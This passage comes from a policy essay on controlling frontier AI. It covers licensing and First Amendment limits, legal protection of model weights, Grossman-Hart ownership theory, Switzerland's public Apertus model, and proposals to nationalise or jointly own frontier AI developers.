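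Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply during training and internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. Officials would need far more technical knowledge to judge an unfinished model than to test one ready for launch.

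Trump would have to sign any of these bills, unless Congress overrode his veto, and he has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

### Capture, favouritism and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. His concern is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the administration's own framework, which three of the largest developers edited and smaller companies cannot read. In September, 28 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Trump that this secrecy put small and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. They accepted that some details might need to stay confidential but wanted the standards and procedures made public.

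Open-source developers left out of government review avoid a month's delay, but they may lose customers who prefer a model that the government has examined. A law could reduce the burden on small companies by setting a high threshold, as California's revenue test does. Stopping large companies from influencing the technical standards would be harder, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models.

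The Center for American Progress also worries about political abuse. It imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee, or holds back one company's model while approving a rival's. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the defence department's treatment of Anthropic, which one federal judge found to be unlawful retaliation for criticism, makes the possibility hard to dismiss. Published criteria and written reasons would help by letting a court compare how officials had treated different companies.

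Delay could also cause harm. If a new model is good at repairing software, a 30-day wait leaves hospitals and banks exposed for longer to attackers who may already have similar tools. Giving approved defenders early access reduces this harm, but only if officials choose the right ones, and a rural hospital is less likely than a large bank to know how to apply.

### What the US Constitution would allow

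A licence requirement for AI would face two constitutional objections in the United States. One concerns the president's authority, since courts are unlikely to accept a permit system for a huge industry unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to demand information about training runs, but that is a much smaller step than forbidding a release.

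The second objection, based on the First Amendment, would apply even to a law passed by Congress. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must decide quickly and, to ban a film, must go to court and bear the burden of proof. Courts later also required that officials follow clear standards, because unlimited discretion lets them punish views they dislike.

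Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption software, which the US government required a licence to export. This rule prevented the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from freely publishing his program's source code online. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

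An open-weight developer could argue that publishing weights is similar. The argument is weaker than Bernstein's because people can read source code but can't learn much by reading billions of weights. The government could also say that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the ideas it expresses. Courts usually give such rules more leeway. A licence that depended on a model's political answers would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

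A law with published capability tests, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would probably have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. The present framework has the short deadline, but its standards are secret and it provides no appeal. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government, as *Freedman* did. Safety advocates disliked how hard the bill would make it to block a model, but a court might see that as a strength.

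### Compared with conditions on data and compute

A licensing law would apply even to developers that don't depend on outside suppliers. Google can ignore most of the conditions that a hospital or a cloud company might set, but it could not legally release a model without approval if the law required it. The law could also require tests that no supplier has the expertise to run, and developers could not avoid its requirements by switching to a supplier with looser terms.

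Congress may take years to pass a licensing law, whereas a hospital can write a contract right away. An administration that does not want to wait has to threaten to use another power, as the administration apparently did with GPT-5.6. Threats work best against companies with a lot to lose, such as those with government contracts or plans to sell shares, and they last only as long as the officials behind them stay interested.

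A licensing authority would still need help from the companies that supply compute, because a developer could avoid a training licence by understating the size of its run or training a second model in secret. The easiest check would be to look at the records of the developer's cloud provider. If the developer had its own data centres, the authority would need to carry out the kind of inspection described earlier.

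National borders limit licensing too. The United States cannot make Moonshot apply for permission to publish weights in Beijing, although it could forbid American cloud companies to host the model. The EU can keep a hosted model off its own market but could not stop its use elsewhere. Export controls on chips can affect a foreign developer before it has trained the model.

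## What owning the weights would add

Most of the levers described so far let a controller refuse more data or chips, or block an export or release. An owner can also decide what happens next, for example by ordering a different model, keeping a finished one private, or testing for another six months for reasons not covered by any contract. How much of this power a state would gain by acquiring a model's weights depends partly on what can legally be owned.

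### What the law protects

Trade secrecy is currently the strongest protection for closed weights. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that in the United States it can cover weight values as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The company does not have to register anything or show that a human wrote the numbers. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, by the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, describes secrecy as particularly suitable when outsiders see only a model's output, as customers of a hosted model do. The protection ends if the developer publishes the weights, and it does not prevent a competitor from independently training a similar model.

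It is doubtful that copyright protects weights. One objection is that they lack a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2024) add another in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that software generates object code from a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. That seems right for pre-training, in which developers choose the data and the method but not the individual weights.

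A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But winning with this argument would be awkward for the developer, because it would help the authors and publishers who say that models contain copies of their work.

The EU has a separate right for databases, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) calls a strong candidate for protecting weights. The right covers only databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating data does not count. That may exclude spending on training, because training creates the weights. Only people and companies based in the EU can claim the right, so OpenAI's US company could not. According to Revera's *Valuing an AI Asset in M&A*, no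 settled EU case law classifies weights as either a database or a computer program.

Contracts bind only those who accept them, so developers protect model weights mainly through secrecy and physical control of the file. A state that acquired a model would have to guard the file just as carefully, for the same reason.

### Title without the means to use it

Owning the weights would let a state sue someone who took them, but running the model requires a copy and enough chips, and improving it requires engineers. Most of the data needed to resume a training run where it stopped is also outside the weights file. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss public model Apertus takes up 132 gigabytes. A full training checkpoint, which also stores the optimiser's working data, takes about 1.2 terabytes.

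Neither file contains the engineers' experience. At one point, training on 256 nodes of the Swiss supercomputer ran at about a tenth of its normal speed, but only after a restart from a checkpoint. The computing centre's engineers traced the fault to a memory limit in the network software. An owner without such engineers could run the existing model but would struggle to train the next one.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, defines building a model as controlling its development, whatever the legal form of the body that does the work. It lists data, computing, energy and engineers as the main requirements. Antoine Bosselut, who co-wrote the guide, also helps lead Apertus. A government can get some of the benefits of ownership without owning the weights by buying a dedicated copy that runs inside its own security perimeter and does not change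 unexpectedly.

The economist Oliver Hart made a similar point about industrial assets in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). In his example, the owner of a power plant considers buying the coal mine next door, which the plant depends on. The purchase would be worth little if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge pay rise before doing what the new owner wanted. A state that bought an AI developer would face the same problem with the developer's leading researchers.

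### The right to decide what a contract leaves open

Hart's lecture builds on a theory of ownership he developed with Sanford Grossman. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every future event. It divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner is whoever holds the residual rights.

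Their simplest example is a publisher that pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract does not cover a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one. If the publisher owned the press, it could order the extra copies itself.

Grossman and Hart practically define ownership as the power to exercise control. A state with legal title to a model but no copy of it and no influence over whoever hosts it would hardly count as an owner by their definition.

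### A dangerous capability nobody foresaw

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model, and three months later a researcher finds that it can break into the control systems of water plants. Nobody expected this, and none of the developer's contracts mentions it. The table compares what three kinds of controller could do.

| Controller | Power over the released model | If the developer refuses to act |
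|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied training data under privacy and deletion terms | Probably none, since the new capability breaches none of those terms | It can withhold future data |
| Compute provider | It can stop serving the model if its contract has a broad safety clause or a right to end the service | The developer can move the weights to another provider |
| State that owns the model and controls its hosting | It can withdraw, restrict or retrain the model without showing a breach | It can replace the managers, if others can run the system |

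The economics are easier to see with numbers. Suppose withdrawal would cost the developer $200 million in profit, and the state values it at $1 billion. If the developer owns the model and no contract term applies, the state has to buy its agreement. Splitting the gain equally gives a price of

$200 million + ($1 billion − $200 million) / 2 = $600 million.

If the state owns the model, it pays nothing to take it offline. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the model goes offline whoever owns it, because both sides have the same information and can bargain freely once the problem is known. Ownership changes who pays, which affects how both sides behave beforehand. A developer that expects the state to make such decisions without compensating it has less reason to invest in the model, but one that expects $600 million for withdrawing a dangerous model has less reason to prevent the danger.

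Bargaining in practice would be slower. Anthropic and the US government could not agree on how serious the weakness in Fable 5 was, let alone on a price for withdrawing it. An owner can act before such a dispute is settled, which is probably the main benefit of ownership in an emergency.

A contract can provide part of this benefit. A state that supplies compute could reserve the right to suspend a model whenever it finds a serious new risk. It would then hold one residual right without buying the others. The parties might still disagree about what counts as serious, and a developer with other suppliers might refuse such a broad clause.

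Owning a model also would not in itself show a state what dangers the model poses. Grossman and Hart assume that a contract could let an outsider observe anything an owner can, although they accept that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. A state that owned a model could order a test that no contract had mentioned, but only if someone thought of the test.

### What Switzerland controls in Apertus

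The AI model Apertus is an example of public ownership. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. These institutions presumably hold title to the weights, if anyone does. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the page for Hack Apertus, a series of public events where teams build on the model.

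ETH Zurich and EPFL published the weights under Apache 2.0. To download them from the official page, users must accept a use policy, and the page records their agreement. The policy is issued in the name of the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between the two institutes. It requires users to cover any claims against the two institutes that arise from their use of the model.

These terms are easily lost when the model is passed on. A post in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that someone who has accepted the policy can redistribute the model under Apache 2.0 alone. The next user then does not have to accept the policy, although the person who redistributed the model may still be bound by it.

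Xu and colleagues do not expect their safeguards to survive release either, so before each release they make a version of the model with the refusals removed, test how useful it would be for serious harm, and give outside evaluators access. A single risk can block publication if it is likely and severe enough. The team describes the model's limited capabilities, more than its trained behaviour, as the main defence against malicious use.

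The institutes therefore had the most power over Apertus when they were deciding whether to publish it. They can still change the official download page, send updates to registered users and decide what goes into later versions, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* promises will be increasingly capable. But they cannot make a company in another country stop using a copy it already has.

Apertus is also far from the frontier. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens for the first version and about 2 trillion more for version 1.5. The usual formula gives

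6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

about one seventieth of Grok 4's estimated total. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, it scored 66% at a length of about 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight Chinese model less than half its size, scored 95%. Apertus did better at calling software tools, where it came within 1.5 points of Meta's Llama 3.3, but that model dates from 2024.

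Some of the gap comes from money and computer time. Apertus received 9 million GPU-hours for version 1.5, worth about $18 million at $2 per hour. The computer was also public, but the team had to share it. For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, so the team trained Apertus on nights and weekends.

Switzerland did gain independence from foreign companies, which cannot withdraw Apertus from a Swiss ministry or change it without warning. Researchers can also inspect all its training data. These are good reasons for a state to own a modest model, but owning one gives the state no control over stronger models elsewhere.

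### Proposals for national and allied projects

Some proposals would have a state own the most capable models. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three forms a US national project could take: nationalising existing developers, starting a separate government project, or partnering with companies. Any of these would probably also have to prevent unauthorised development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones.

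Others object mainly to who has the power now. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. President Trump raised a much more limited idea in June 2026, when he said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A minority stake need not bring any control, as the Intel deal showed.

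*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for joint ownership, a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and private companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects that training runs could reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 200 times Grok 4's total, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Allies could share that cost. They also have resources the United States needs, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, and researchers in Britain and Canada.

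Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse, the national project first for security, and private projects first for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The case for an allied project is that one leader would find it harder to misuse a system secretly if several governments and companies had to know about it. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, with allies usually only informed or consulted, so their main protection would be the threat to leave.

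The partnership would start with a pilot and grow if it worked. Chipmakers would eventually sell their most advanced chips preferentially, or even exclusively, to the project. Private developers could join it, build on its models or train smaller ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that if the US government monopolised the compute needed for a purely American project, the result could resemble nationalisation even though the companies stayed private. Both plans therefore depend more on controlling chips than on acquiring existing weights.

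### Buying or seizing a developer

A US president would need authority from Congress to take over a developer. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation. The requirement would probably cover secret weights as well as buildings, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the same amendment.

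A developer might also claim that taking its model violated its freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so this argument looks weaker than a claim for compensation.

Belfield estimates that nationalising the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political resistance to taking them for less. He considers a willing partnership much more likely, partly because the Defense Production Act gives the government only limited power to direct companies.

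Buying a single model would be cheaper, but the model would soon be outdated unless the state kept the staff and paid for new chips. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use 25 times as much compute in two years.

### Power, talent and competition

A state that owned the leading models could use them against its own citizens or its political opponents. Belfield warns that a national project would concentrate power and could undermine democracy, and that rival states might respond by making threats or racing faster. Ackerman's complaint about private power is fair, but moving that power to a president would leave it concentrated. The risk of abuse would depend largely on whether courts and legislators could inspect the project, and the secrecy around the White House's review framework is not encouraging.

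Security rules could drive researchers away. Belfield writes that protection against foreign intelligence services might involve windowless secure rooms, restrictions on travel, and vetting of employees' finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Some government sites admit only citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. Those who left could take their skills to a rival. The rules would also slow down research, but weaker security would make the weights easier to steal.

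In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central management or public ownership. That history is a reason for caution about such calls, but it does not rule out unusual risks from AI.

Hart offers a more useful test in his work on prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. A private prison can save money by hiring unskilled guards if its contract doesn't forbid it, so public ownership makes more sense where preventing violence is the main concern. Private managers have a stronger incentive to find new ideas, which favors private ownership where those ideas matter more. Competition also strengthens the case for private ownership if customers notice poor quality and leave.

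Frontier AI has both features. A developer in a hurry can cut back on safety tests, and customers may not notice if the harm falls on other people. But much of the models' value comes from rapid innovation, and researchers have less reason to develop new ideas when an owner can overrule them. The theory supports public control of a few dangerous decisions more clearly than public ownership of whole companies.

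### What an owner cannot reach

Ownership covers one model or company, while other controls can affect many developers at once. If the US government owned Claude, it would have no more control over Kimi K3 than it has now. A chip export rule affects Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and other Chinese developers that need the chips. A licensing law would apply to every company that wanted to release a model in the United States.

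An owner also has no practical control over copies that others already hold. A compute provider can at least refuse to run such a copy on its own machines, and several large providers acting together could make it harder to offer a popular service based on one.

Distillation creates a new file that the owner of the original model has no clear claim to. Trade secret law might help the owner if a competitor used fraudulent accounts to distill the model. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret* describes distillation as a way to extract trade secrets, though a court would still have to decide what secret the model's answers revealed and whether the competitor obtained it improperly.

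Owning the weights gives even less control over a successor trained from scratch, because the successor need not contain anything from the old model. The owner could sue former employees who took secret code or training methods, but it could not stop them from using their general skills. Hart mentions non-compete agreements as one way to limit this kind of risk, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce them, so engineers who left a nationalised laboratory there could start another company immediately. They would still need thousands of chips, so a compute provider or a government with authority over training could set conditions that the owner of their old model could not.
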